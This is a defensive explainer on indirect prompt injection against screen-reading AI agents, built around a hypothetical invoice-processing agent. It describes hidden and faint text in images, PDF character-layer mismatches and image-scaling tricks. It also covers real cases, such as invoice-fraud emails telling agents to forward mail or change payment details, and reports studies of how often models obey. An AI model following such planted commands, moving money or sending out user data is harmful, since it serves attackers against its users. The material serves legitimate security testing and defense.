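# Securing screen-reading AI agents against instructions in images and documents

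## How agents read screens and documents, and how text becomes an instruction

A screen-reading agent is an AI system that looks at screenshots and acts through clicks, keystrokes or tool calls. It is built around a vision-language model, which takes text and images as input and produces text. Developers use these agents to fill out forms, test websites and do office work in software that has no better interface for programs. The agent reads whatever appears on the screen, including text written by strangers, and if that text contains an instruction, the agent may follow it.

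A hypothetical importing company uses an AI agent in its accounts department. Suppliers send scanned invoices in English, Thai and Arabic. The agent opens each scan, finds the supplier, the amount and the bank account, and prepares a payment in a web portal for a member of staff to approve. The company trusts its staff and, for the most part, the portal, but it cannot control what a supplier, or someone posing as one, prints on an invoice.

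### The loop

*Computer use tool*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes how such an agent works. The user states a task. The model requests a screenshot, and the developer's application captures the screen and sends back the image. The model then picks an action, such as left-clicking at specific pixel coordinates in the screenshot or typing a string. The application performs the action on a real or virtual machine and returns the result. The model usually requests another screenshot to see what happened, and the cycle repeats with no input from the user until the model replies without requesting an action or reaches a limit set by the developer.

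Claude may return several actions in one round, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. Such a batch can finish a multistep operation within one turn, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to check before each action. OpenAI's guide to computer use recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a short program, with loops and conditions, that operates the interface. An approval screen designed for single clicks would work poorly with either approach.

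Old screenshots also stay in the model's input, because each request normally resends the conversation so far, including images. For its newest models, Anthropic advises developers against deleting earlier screenshots themselves, because the deletion invalidates the reasoning that came after. So an invoice that the accounts agent opened in the third round may still be in its input in the thirtieth, when it is typing into the payment form.

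Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey, write the loop as a policy:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g, c)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at that step, $h_t$ is the state it carries over from earlier steps, $g$ is the user's goal, and $c$ is the set of constraints on the task. The company sets $g$ and $c$. An outsider who gets text onto the screen controls part of $o_t$, and through it part of every later $h_t$. The survey calls these observations "mixed-trust by default" because the user's wishes, harmless interface text and an attacker's words can all arrive in one stream.

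Earlier agents mostly worked from a web page's HTML code or from the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser provides for assistive software. According to *GUICrafter* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these descriptions were inconsistent and volatile and scaled badly, so developers turned to agents that use screenshots instead. Both kinds of agent remain in use. OpenAI offers one set of tools built on screenshots and another that returns page text and a list of controls, and an application can combine them.

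### Four routes from a document to the model

When an agent opens a document on screen, the model receives it as part of a screenshot. Many applications send the file itself instead, and how its contents reach the model then depends on the file and the provider.

The simplest way for an agent to read a document is through its character layer. A PDF exported from a word processor stores its text as characters, which software can copy out and pass to the model like any typed message. This discards the layout but keeps all the text in the layer, including text a person can't see. For example, job applicants have put white text on the white background of their résumés to try to sway the AI systems that rank them. A scan has no character layer unless the scanner's software added one.

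Systems traditionally read scans with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the text in an image into characters. A typical pipeline finds the lines of text, recognises the characters in each, puts the lines into reading order and passes the transcript on. Any step can introduce errors, which carry over into the next. Converting the image to text also matters for security. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, followed planted commands far more often in OCR transcripts of pages than in images of the same pages, even though the transcripts contained recognition errors.

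The third route skips the transcript and works directly from the image. Donut, which Geewook Kim and colleagues published in 2022, converted a page image into structured output without a separate OCR engine. Pix2Struct, published by Kenton Lee and colleagues a year later, was trained to read by reconstructing the code behind screenshots of web pages. Both were specialised models, but general-purpose models now routinely read images directly too. Google's *Document understanding* describes Gemini models as reading PDFs with "native vision", and the edition for Google's Vertex AI cloud service lists OCR for scanned PDFs as "not used by default".

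Some systems give the model both page images and extracted text, and a deployer may be using this combination without having chosen it. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system does this for each page of a PDF. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment for PDFs on models with vision, while Word and PowerPoint files arrive as text only. The text and the image can differ, so if an invoice's text layer contains a sentence that the visible page does not, the model receives it but a clerk checking the page never sees it. Converting an invoice from Word to PDF before upload also changes which attacks can reach the model, though the people involved may not think of it as a security decision.

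### Patches, and what happens to small type

A vision-language model does not take in an image pixel by pixel. Software first cuts it into small squares, called patches, and a component called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. For Claude, Anthropic's *Vision* gives the patch as 28 by 28 pixels and the cost of an image as

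$$\lceil \text{width}/28 \rceil \times \lceil \text{height}/28 \rceil$$

visual tokens, one per patch. Each model has a ceiling on that number and another on the longer side of the image. On the standard tier both ceilings happen to be 1,568; on the high-resolution tier, which covers Claude 4.7 and later, they are 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels. An image above either ceiling shrinks until it fits.

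Images usually reach the token limit before the limit on side length. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, within the limit on both sides, but it needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. A standard-tier model therefore receives it at 924 by 1,307 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. Other providers use different calculations but also shrink large images. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 35,344 patches for a 6,000-pixel square image at its original size and 2,500 after resizing for the "high" detail setting, which reduces each edge from 188 patches to 50.

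An A4 invoice scanned at 200 dots per inch is 1,654 pixels wide. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so 10-point type on that scan is 10/72 × 200, or about 28 pixels high. Reducing the page to 876 pixels wide, one of three widths that Liu and colleagues tested, shrinks the type to about 15 pixels. That height includes room for tall letters and for tails below the line; the body of a small letter such as "e" takes up roughly half of it.

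| Width at which the model receives the page | Height of 10-point type | Body of a small letter, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,654 px (the scan itself) | 28 px | 14 px |
| 1,624 px (Claude, high-resolution tier) | 27 px | 14 px |
| 924 px (Claude, standard tier) | 16 px | 8 px |
| 876 px (one test setting) | 15 px | 7 px |

A patch is about as tall as one line of this type at full size. At 876 pixels, with normal line spacing, it spans about a line and a half, and each letter has a little over a quarter of its former pixels. Strokes merge, and no later step can restore the lost detail. Small marks are probably lost first. Several Arabic letters differ only in their dots, and Thai places vowel signs and tone marks above and below its consonants, so text in the accounts agent's three languages is unlikely to degrade at the same rate.

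The blur from shrinking an image is not reliable protection. It obscures the supplier's real account number as much as a planted order, and the attacker, unlike the honest supplier, can choose the type size to suit the model. The amount of blur also depends on the model. Switching from a standard-tier to a high-resolution model nearly restores the 200-dot scan, so fine print that was illegible in last year's tests may be clear in this year's deployment. On live screens, the model can also ask for a zoom, which returns one region at full resolution. Shrinking also has a practical limit. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, screenshots below 960 by 540 pixels lose too much detail for the model to identify small interface elements accurately.

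The vision encoder also lets patches exchange information before the language model receives them, which makes injected commands harder to remove. Liu and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose internals are open to inspection. They planted a command to add a marker to the answer, then blocked the rest of the model from using the positions that held the command. With a text document, the command's success rate fell from about 91% to zero. With a page image, it fell only from 53% to 47%, and reached zero only when they blocked the entire page, because the encoder had already spread the command into the surrounding positions. The test covered a single, fairly small model, but if others behave likewise, a defense that removes a suspicious region has to paint over the pixels before encoding, since discarding the matching tokens afterwards would be too late.

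### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means inserting instructions into a model's input so that it follows them instead of the ones it should follow. In direct prompt injection, the user types these instructions, usually to override the application developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants them in content the agent reads, so that the agent serves the third party instead of its user. The accounts agent mainly faces indirect injection. Because its invoices are scans, it mainly encounters image-borne instructions, which reach the model as pixels rather than characters.

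Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though an attack can combine the two. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its maker has trained it to refuse, while an injected instruction may be routine. For example, entering a new bank account for a supplier is part of the accounts agent's job, and the request is harmful only because of who made it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to stop this kind of attack, because the request doesn't look dangerous.

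The obvious remedy would be to tell the model which part of its input is data and which part is orders. Conventional software can enforce such a line. A well-written database program fixes the command first and inserts the supplier's name afterwards as a plain value, so that a name which happens to look like a command stays a name. A language model has no equivalent step. Liu and colleagues write its response to a poisoned document as

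$$y = M(S, Q, D \oplus A)$$

where $S$ is the developer's policy, $Q$ the user's question, $D$ the document and $A$ the instruction that the attacker has inserted into it. All four go into the same function $M$. Developers do label the parts, and they train models to give the developer and the user precedence over retrieved material, but the model has learned to respect those labels the way it has learned everything else, from examples and imperfectly. In this experiment every model received a system prompt telling it to treat the document as untrusted. On plain text documents, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still appended the attacker's marker 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 2%. Training can evidently achieve a lot. It still leaves a rate and not a guarantee, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that defenders may never be able to shut out prompt injection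 as they did the older database attacks.

Better training would not remove a further difficulty, which is that honest documents also contain instructions the agent should follow. An invoice normally includes instructions to pay by a certain date, into a certain account, with a certain reference, and the accounts agent is supposed to comply. A blanket rule to ignore instructions in documents would leave it unable to do its job. The company wants the invoice to determine only a few values, and the model has to infer that limit from the task unless something outside the model imposes it. Some designs try to impose it by using separate models for reading and acting.

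Written words misled vision models before agents became a concern. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, would mistake an apple for an iPod if the apple had a paper label reading "iPod". The label was false, but it contained no instruction. The term "prompt injection" spread in 2022, when the input was typed text. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves instructions where an application will look, without touching the application itself. The same year Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues put such instructions in images and sounds. Models still lacked a way to turn an image into an action. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison identified the ability to return the coordinates of points in a screenshot as the most important new feature of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5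 Sonnet. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this, so they could not reliably say where to click. Anthropic now warns that instructions on web pages or inside images may override the user's own.

Models can act on words in a picture. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models one harmless instruction at a time, and the models almost always complied, whether the instruction came as text or as an image. A modality gap, a difference in how often a model obeys the same instruction in the two forms, appeared only when instructions competed.

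### Counting a success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent follows the injected instruction. Researchers report it beside utility, which is how well the agent does its legitimate task. An agent can do that task well and still follow the injected instruction. In one trial by Liu and colleagues, Qwen correctly gave an author's birth year as 1961 from both a text document and an image of it, but the answer from the text also included the attacker's marker. A test that checked only the birth year would have passed both answers. Similarly, the accounts agent could extract every figure on an invoice correctly and still follow an instruction in it to add a second payee.

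The rate also depends on what the tester counts. Liu and colleagues distinguish execution, where the response performs the requested kind of operation, from strict success, where it also reproduces the attacker's exact text. When the target was a random string of characters, Qwen often attempted the operation on page images but got the string wrong. For the accounts agent, the better measure depends on the action. If the attacker plants an account number, strict success is better, because a payment with one wrong digit will probably fail. Execution is better for an order to delete a pending payment, since the agent can do the damage without reproducing any exact text.

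## Listing where outsiders can put text in front of the agent

Before the company can test or defend its accounts agent, it has to know whose words the agent reads. The scanned invoice is the obvious source, but the agent also sees the email it was attached to, the file name, the payment portal and anything else on the screen.

### Making the inventory

A company can start its inventory by running the agent through a typical week's work and saving everything the application sends to the model, including screenshots, files and extracted text. A list written from memory tends to miss things that nobody thinks of as input, such as a notification in the corner of the desktop or the preview pane of a mail program. For each item in the recording, someone then notes who can write there, whether a person would notice the text, and what the agent could do next.

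The question "Who can write there?" applies to each piece of text, not to the page or program that displays it. The company mostly trusts its payment portal, but the portal displays names and payment references that suppliers chose. If the agent copies a supplier's name from an invoice into the company's records, the name may appear months later on a page that only employees can edit. On public websites, the writer is often a stranger to the site's owner. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a Reddit comment could carry instructions to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Both work for Brave, which makes its own browser.

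Whether a person would notice the text depends on attention as well as eyesight. A clerk who approves forty payments in a morning will check the supplier and amount but probably skip the small print under the bank details. When the agent works unattended, even large, plain text can go unnoticed.

The question "What could the agent do next?" covers the rest of the session, because earlier screenshots stay in the model's input. One demonstration in Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) needed two web pages. The first contained text that imitated a request from the user and gave permission to share personal data with a particular website. The second relied on that permission to make the agent open Gmail, collect the emails and send them to the attacker. An inventory that rated each page separately would have underestimated both. Trail of Bits did this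 work before Perplexity launched Comet, and the company's security lead said it helped them find and close gaps.

A place belongs at the top of the list if an outsider can put text there and the agent can move money or send data out after reading it. The company has to redo the list whenever the agent gains a tool, starts reading a new kind of file or switches to a model that sees finer detail.

### Common entry points

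On a shopping site, sellers upload the product images, and buyers expect to see words in them, such as labels and discount badges. An instruction in the same style doesn't stand out, and an agent comparing products may go on to buy one. Advertisers can put text on pages they don't own, and an ad slot can change between visits, so a page that was clean during the recording may not be clean the next day. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found live web pages with instructions aimed at AI systems that review ads, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*.

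Pop-ups are awkward because the agent usually has to deal with them before it can continue. In a screenshot, a web page's imitation of a system dialog can look identical to a real one. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect injections, includes 788 attacked pages that use a fake verification. Another 177 use part of a web address, which an agent may see in the browser's address bar.

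Anyone who knows an email address can write to it. The sender chooses the subject line, the display name and the names of any attachments, and the agent may see all of these in the inbox without opening a message. Outsiders' text can also reach work chat, through guests who post there and programs that copy customer tickets or web forms into a channel.

Anyone with permission to edit or comment on a shared document can add text that the agent may read. Researchers at the security company ActiveFence hid prompts in Google Workspace files and got Perplexity's Comet to display phishing links (*Perplexing*, 2025). Perplexity later judged the flaw to be more serious than it had at first.

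A scanned form can contain text from anyone who designed, filled in, stamped or handled it. People tend to follow a diagram's boxes and arrows without reading every label, and a diagram copied from elsewhere keeps its original labels. File names are easy to forget because a check of a document's contents doesn't cover them. Mail programs often cut off a long name on screen, while the application may pass the whole name to the model.

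### What a person sees and what the model receives

Text that differs only slightly in brightness or colour from its background can be invisible to people but legible to software, which compares numbers. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described using such text against the Comet browser, whose assistant lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. The researchers put faint instructions in an image on a page. When a user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text (probably with OCR, though the researchers couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public) and passed it to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. The assistant then followed the hidden instructions using the browser's tools. Willison's post of the same title describes the published example, in which the assistant looked up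 the user's email address and sent it to an outside website.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. The next day, Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity's earlier statement that it had fixed a vulnerability found by Brave referred to the August flaw, and Willison couldn't tell from Brave's post whether the company had done anything about the screenshots. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* covers BrowseSafe, a detector for malicious instructions in web pages that Perplexity built later.

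Visible text can also redirect an agent. Chaikin and Sahib tested Fellou, another AI browser, and found that merely asking it to open a page let visible text on that page redirect it. Attackers can also hide text more thoroughly than Brave did. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* that in July 2026 the security company DeepKeep used an image that looked blank to people to make a model create an extra administrator account.

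Shrinking an image can change what it appears to show. Resizing software computes each new pixel from a few of the old ones and may give some of them far more weight than others. By altering mainly the pixels with the most weight, an attacker can produce an image that looks ordinary at full size but shows something else when shrunk. Qixue Xiao and colleagues described this in 2019 as a way to fool image classifiers. The attack depends on the resizing method and the final size, so it won't work on every system. But AI providers routinely shrink large images, so a clerk who opens the original file may see a different picture from the one the model receives. Where possible, the recording for the inventory should include the resized image.

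The third mismatch is between a PDF's character layer and its visible page. Hidden text alone doesn't prove an attack, because scanning software commonly adds an invisible OCR transcript to make pages searchable. But whoever made the file decided what went into that layer, even if the page looks like a plain scan.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) compared how AI assistants handled two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page. Both showed five problems and an optional challenge. The character layer of one version also contained a sixth problem and several instructions for AI systems, including a request to state which model was answering. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet. With the altered quiz, neither assistant visibly followed the hidden instructions, but both solved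 the sixth problem and remarked that it wasn't on the printed page.

Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the test can't show how often each result would occur. It does suggest an attack that is easy to overlook, because the sixth problem looked like more of the work the user had requested and didn't tell the assistants to disobey anyone. A second bank account or an extra charge in an invoice's character layer could work the same way, even on a model that reliably ignores commands in documents. Software can compare the two layers before the agent opens a file, but only if someone has listed the character layer as an entry point.

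### Attempts outside the laboratory

*Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that hidden prompts were discovered in several papers on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025. One prompt, in white text on a white page, asked any language model that a reviewer might use for a favourable verdict. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists affected papers by the type of prompt. Ten had a short demand for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and others had longer instructions. The list is a lower bound, and it is evidence that authors tried to influence reviews, not that any review changed. It concerns text layers rather than images, since a screenshot can't capture white text on a white background.

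*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the most detailed count for the web. The team searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million, across 285 hosts. The abstract reports a larger total of 15,300 beside a figure of 1.2 billion URLs, but that total includes injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

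Site operators placed 81% of the injections in the crawl on their own sites. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, placed 18%, and commenters placed about 2%. Across the whole collection, the most common aim was to make AI systems produce garbage. Thousands of other injections tried to protect content from copying or to expose automated visitors, and only 13 tried to extract data.

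The search covered only text, so the count excludes instructions in images. About 70% of the injections it found were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in a page's code, and so would never appear in a screenshot. Another 4,608 were in page elements that a browser can display. When the team loaded those pages in January 2026, 236 injections (about 1.5% of the collection) were visible, 2,703 were present but hidden, and the rest were gone or on pages that wouldn't load. The share that a screen-reading agent could pick up is probably somewhat higher than 1.5%, because the team counted text as hidden if its contrast fell below a common accessibility standard, and models can read some text that fails it.

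Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 100 of the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four text-based formats. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. These rates are for summarisation, and an agent with tools could follow injections more or less often.

Google also searched Common Crawl for a report published in April 2026. Its researchers selected pages containing known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of the suspicious text and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the initial number may have been very small.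 This search also examined page text, not images, and it missed most social media.

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

The cases closest to the accounts agent come from email. In October 2026 Sublime Security, an email security company, reported an invoice fraud campaign aimed at financial controllers. The messages asked for about $88,000 and posed as notes from the target's own executives. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that they also contained invisible text telling any AI agent with access to the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF to an address apparently meant for accounts payable. The forged invoice would then arrive from a colleague's mailbox. When Sublime tried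 the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary and some recommended reporting it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a similar case described by Barracuda, another security company, in which hidden text in an invoice email told an AI assistant to add an urgent task changing a vendor's payment details. Neither source mentions a loss.

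Such orders to agents were still unusual in email as of mid-2026. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) write that almost all the injections Sublime saw were meant to make AI security tools judge a message harmless. One example is a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, described in SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. An interviewee in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* had counted a few dozen cases of similar hidden text in one week and had not seen it work.

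Some hidden text has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft (2026) looked for hidden prompts in email by searching for a range of invisible characters. A naive search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. A refined search mostly found ordinary phishing that used the characters to get past filters.

Brave, ActiveFence, DeepKeep, Trail of Bits and Howard all ran their own demonstrations, as did the four research teams in Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026), who broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The manuscripts, web pages and fraudulent emails were real attempts, but they relied on text. None of these sources documents a victim of an instruction placed in an image. This is weak reassurance, because neither web count looked for such instructions, and a company that paid the wrong account might attribute the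 loss to ordinary invoice fraud.

### The accounts agent's list

| What the agent sees | Who can write there | Would a clerk notice? | What the agent could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print on the scanned invoice | The supplier, or someone posing as one | Yes, on a full reading | Enter the wrong bank account or amount |
| Faint or tiny text on the scan | The same people | Probably not | Add a payee or delete a pending payment |
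| The PDF's character layer | Whoever made the file | No | The same, if the application extracts text |
| The email and the attachment's name | Anyone who can send mail to the company | Only the parts on display | Open the wrong file, or forward it if the agent can send mail |
| Supplier names and references in the portal | Suppliers, through earlier invoices | Only when viewing that record | Alter a payment to a different supplier |
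| Notices and pop-ups in the portal | The portal's operator, or someone whose content it displays | Only when watching the screen | Accept a change or leave the portal |

The staff member who approves the payment is a weaker safeguard than the table might suggest. They see a finished draft with the account number already filled in. Comparing that number with the invoice won't help if the fraudster printed the same number there, so the approver has to compare it with a record that predates the invoice.

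The third column also assumes that the clerk can read the document's language. If nobody who approves payments reads Thai, an instruction in Thai is effectively hidden from them, even in large type.

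## Testing whether a model obeys text in a document image

Text on a scanned invoice belongs near the top of the accounts agent's list of risks. The danger of a command planted there depends on how often the model obeys it. The company can measure this by testing the model alone, before connecting it to the payment portal.

A matched test gives the model the same document, question and command twice, once as text and once as a page image. Counting how often the model obeys a command planted in a scan would show the company little on its own, because a low count could mean that the model gives the user's request priority, that the command was weak, or that the model couldn't read the page. Comparing the text and image results helps to separate these explanations.

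### The matched test

1. Collect documents like those the agent will handle, and write a question with a known answer for each.
2. Give the model each clean document as text and then as page images, ask the question and score the answers.
3. Plant a harmless command in the document, for example to add a code to the reply. Leave the facts behind the answer alone, and choose a code that appears nowhere else.
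4. Produce the text version and the page images from the same altered document, so that the words and their position match.
5. Run both versions with the same system prompt and the same question, always supplied as text.
6. Record two results for each run: whether the model carried out the command, and whether it answered the question.

In the notation used earlier, the text run produces $M(S, Q, D \oplus A)$ and the image run produces

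$$M(S, Q, R(D \oplus A))$$

where $R$ is the software that turns the document into page images. The modality gap is the attack success rate on images minus the rate on text.

The text run is a control. If the model ignores the command there too, ignoring it on the page is little evidence of how the model treats images. The clean runs check that the model can read the page, because a model that can't will look perfectly secure.

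A scanned invoice has no text version to start from, so the company could type up mock invoices, print them and scan them on the office scanner. This would give it the exact text for one arm of the test and realistically blurred images for the other.

Liu and colleagues ran the matched test on 191 English documents with questions: 80 about research papers, 69 about documents from mixed fields and 42 that need evidence from several passages. They used three commands. "Append" told the model to add a marker on a new line after its answer. "Format" told it to put the marker and the answer on one line in a set pattern, and "replace" told it to give a fixed phrase instead of the answer. Each command came in two wordings. For each command, the attack success rate is

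$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\frac{x_{i1}+x_{i2}}{2}$$

where $n_d$ is the number of documents in collection $d$, and $x_{i1}$ and $x_{i2}$ are 1 if the model carried out the first or second wording on document $i$ and 0 if it didn't. The three collections count equally, so a document in the smallest one has nearly twice the weight of a research paper.

### What six models did

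The table shows how often each model carried out each command, in percent, first in text and then in page images.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78 → 5.01 | 71.72 → 11.35 | 98.73 → 77.96 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95 → 0.00 | 72.12 → 0.00 | 29.53 → 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 → 0.00 | 5.11 → 0.00 | 0.93 → 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97 → 47.27 | 97.85 → 59.79 | 30.57 → 0.24 |
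| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10 → 4.48 | 61.63 → 1.92 | 0.24 → 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87 → 0.61 | 89.26 → 6.69 | 3.60 → 0.00 |

Every rate fell when the document was an image, but two models still often followed the commands in it. Gemini obeyed about half of the append and format commands, and Qwen replaced its answer on 78% of the pages.

GPT-5-nano and Haiku both scored zero on images for append and format. Haiku also rarely obeyed when the document was sent as text, but GPT-5-nano obeyed more than 70% of the time, so its safety depended on the document being sent as an image. If someone later changed the application to send extracted text, GPT-5-nano's rate could rise sharply, while Haiku's would barely change.

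The drop doesn't seem to come from poor reading of the documents. The researchers scored clean answers with F1, which measures how far the words of a reply overlap with a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. On the original questions, each model's F1 on images was 93% to 102% of its F1 on text. Qwen answered perfectly on both text and images for 46 documents, but even on those it obeyed the append command 72% of the time in text and 3% in images.

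*Render Before Reading* also found that ten models obeyed instructions in images less often than instructions in text, and it attributes the gap to training that teaches models to follow instructions mostly in text. Three of the ten still made the attacker's tool call more than half the time on one of the two benchmarks when the instruction was in an image. The six models that Liu and colleagues tested are all among their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, so a company using a larger model needs to run its own tests.

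### Type size, blur and position

A page's appearance can change the result as much as the choice of model. Liu and colleagues varied the type size and resolution for Qwen on 90 of the documents. Increasing either one raised obedience to the replace command by more than 25 percentage points. Low resolution gave some protection but also hurt the legitimate work, reducing clean F1 from 48.7 at the default setting to 42.2 at the lowest.

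Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested four older models on 1,000 prompts, each presented as plain text and as black text on a white image in twelve type sizes. They also blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded the images. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and "best size" is the type size at which each model complied most often.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
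|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Image, best size | 7.7 | 21.6 | 75.5 | 48.2 |
| Image, smallest type | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| Image, turned 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |

The requests were harmful and the user told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so this was a jailbreak test. A low rate can mean that the model read the request and refused it. The team also switched off the providers' guardrails for the three commercial models. The absolute rates therefore don't predict how the accounts agent would treat a routine-looking instruction on an invoice.

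The effect of legibility is more likely to carry over. Success rose steeply just above the smallest type size, then levelled off before type reached 15 or 16 pixels, the size of ordinary 10-point print after the shrinking described earlier. Qwen and Mistral still complied with 15% to 27% of requests even at the smallest type size and the heaviest blur. Rotating the page cut Claude's and Mistral's rates by about half but changed GPT-4o's little, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as relatively stable under rotation.

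The command's position and wording also affect whether a model obeys it. In the 90-document subset, Qwen never carried out the append command when it was inside the page's text. When Liu and colleagues reworded the command and put it on its own page, Qwen reproduced the requested text on more than half of the images. They then varied position and wording separately. Moving a replace command farther from the passage that held the answer raised the success rate on images. Among three wordings, the most effective had a success rate 18 to 30 points higher than the plainest, and a wording that tied for best in text came last in images. An attack list tuned on text may therefore underestimate the risk from scans. Printing the format command twice raised its success rate by 24 points, but repeating the append command had little effect.

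### Reading and following

When a model ignores a command in an image, the company needs to know why. If the model couldn't read the text, the protection could disappear with the next upgrade. There are better grounds for confidence if the model read the command and still followed the user.

Liu and colleagues asked three models separate questions about the same pages. For one, the model had to copy out the planted passage without acting on it. For another, it had to state which operation the passage requested and with what marker or phrase. The table compares these results with how often the model carried out the command when asked only the user's question. All figures are percentages for page images.

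| Model and command | Copied it out | Identified it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, append | 52 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 37 | 86 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91 | 91 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 96 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 67 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 76 | 49 | 77 |

Gemini read nearly all of the replace commands but carried out none, so illegibility can't explain why it didn't obey them. A low score on the reading questions is harder to interpret, because a model may obey a command instead of copying it out. Qwen did this in 89 of 90 cases when the researchers asked it to copy out replace commands from text documents.

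Another test left the pages unchanged and varied the user's instructions. In one version, the user forbade the model to carry out operations requested by the document. In the other, the user allowed these operations without specifying them. With permission, Gemini obeyed every command in both text and images, and Qwen's obedience on images rose sharply. The models had evidently been able to read many of the commands they had ignored. Even with permission, GPT-5-nano obeyed commands in images much less often than commands in text, so it may have misread some of those in images.

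A system prompt that tells the accounts agent to "follow the payment instructions on the invoice" sounds harmless but resembles the permission in this experiment. The company should therefore run the test with the exact prompts it plans to use. Forbidding the agent to obey instructions in documents isn't a complete remedy, since Qwen obeyed nearly every append and format command in text documents after the user had forbidden it.

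Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, sorted failed attacks by cause. They took 50 requests that GPT-4o had complied with when given as text but not when given as degraded images. With the smallest type, GPT-4o said it couldn't read 35 of them and refused 10. With larger type turned on its side, it said it couldn't read 12 and refused 28. The attack success rate was zero in both conditions, but for largely different reasons.

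One way to handle commands the model couldn't read is to exclude them when calculating how often it obeys. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) did this in a jailbreak test that used mirrored text, because a refusal shows nothing about safety if the model never recovered the request. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B failed to recover 21% of the prompts. Dropping those cases gives different models different test sets, so the paper also reports results for the full set. A company should report both rates too, because the full rate measures its current exposure, while the rate on commands the model could read suggests how a model that reads better would behave.

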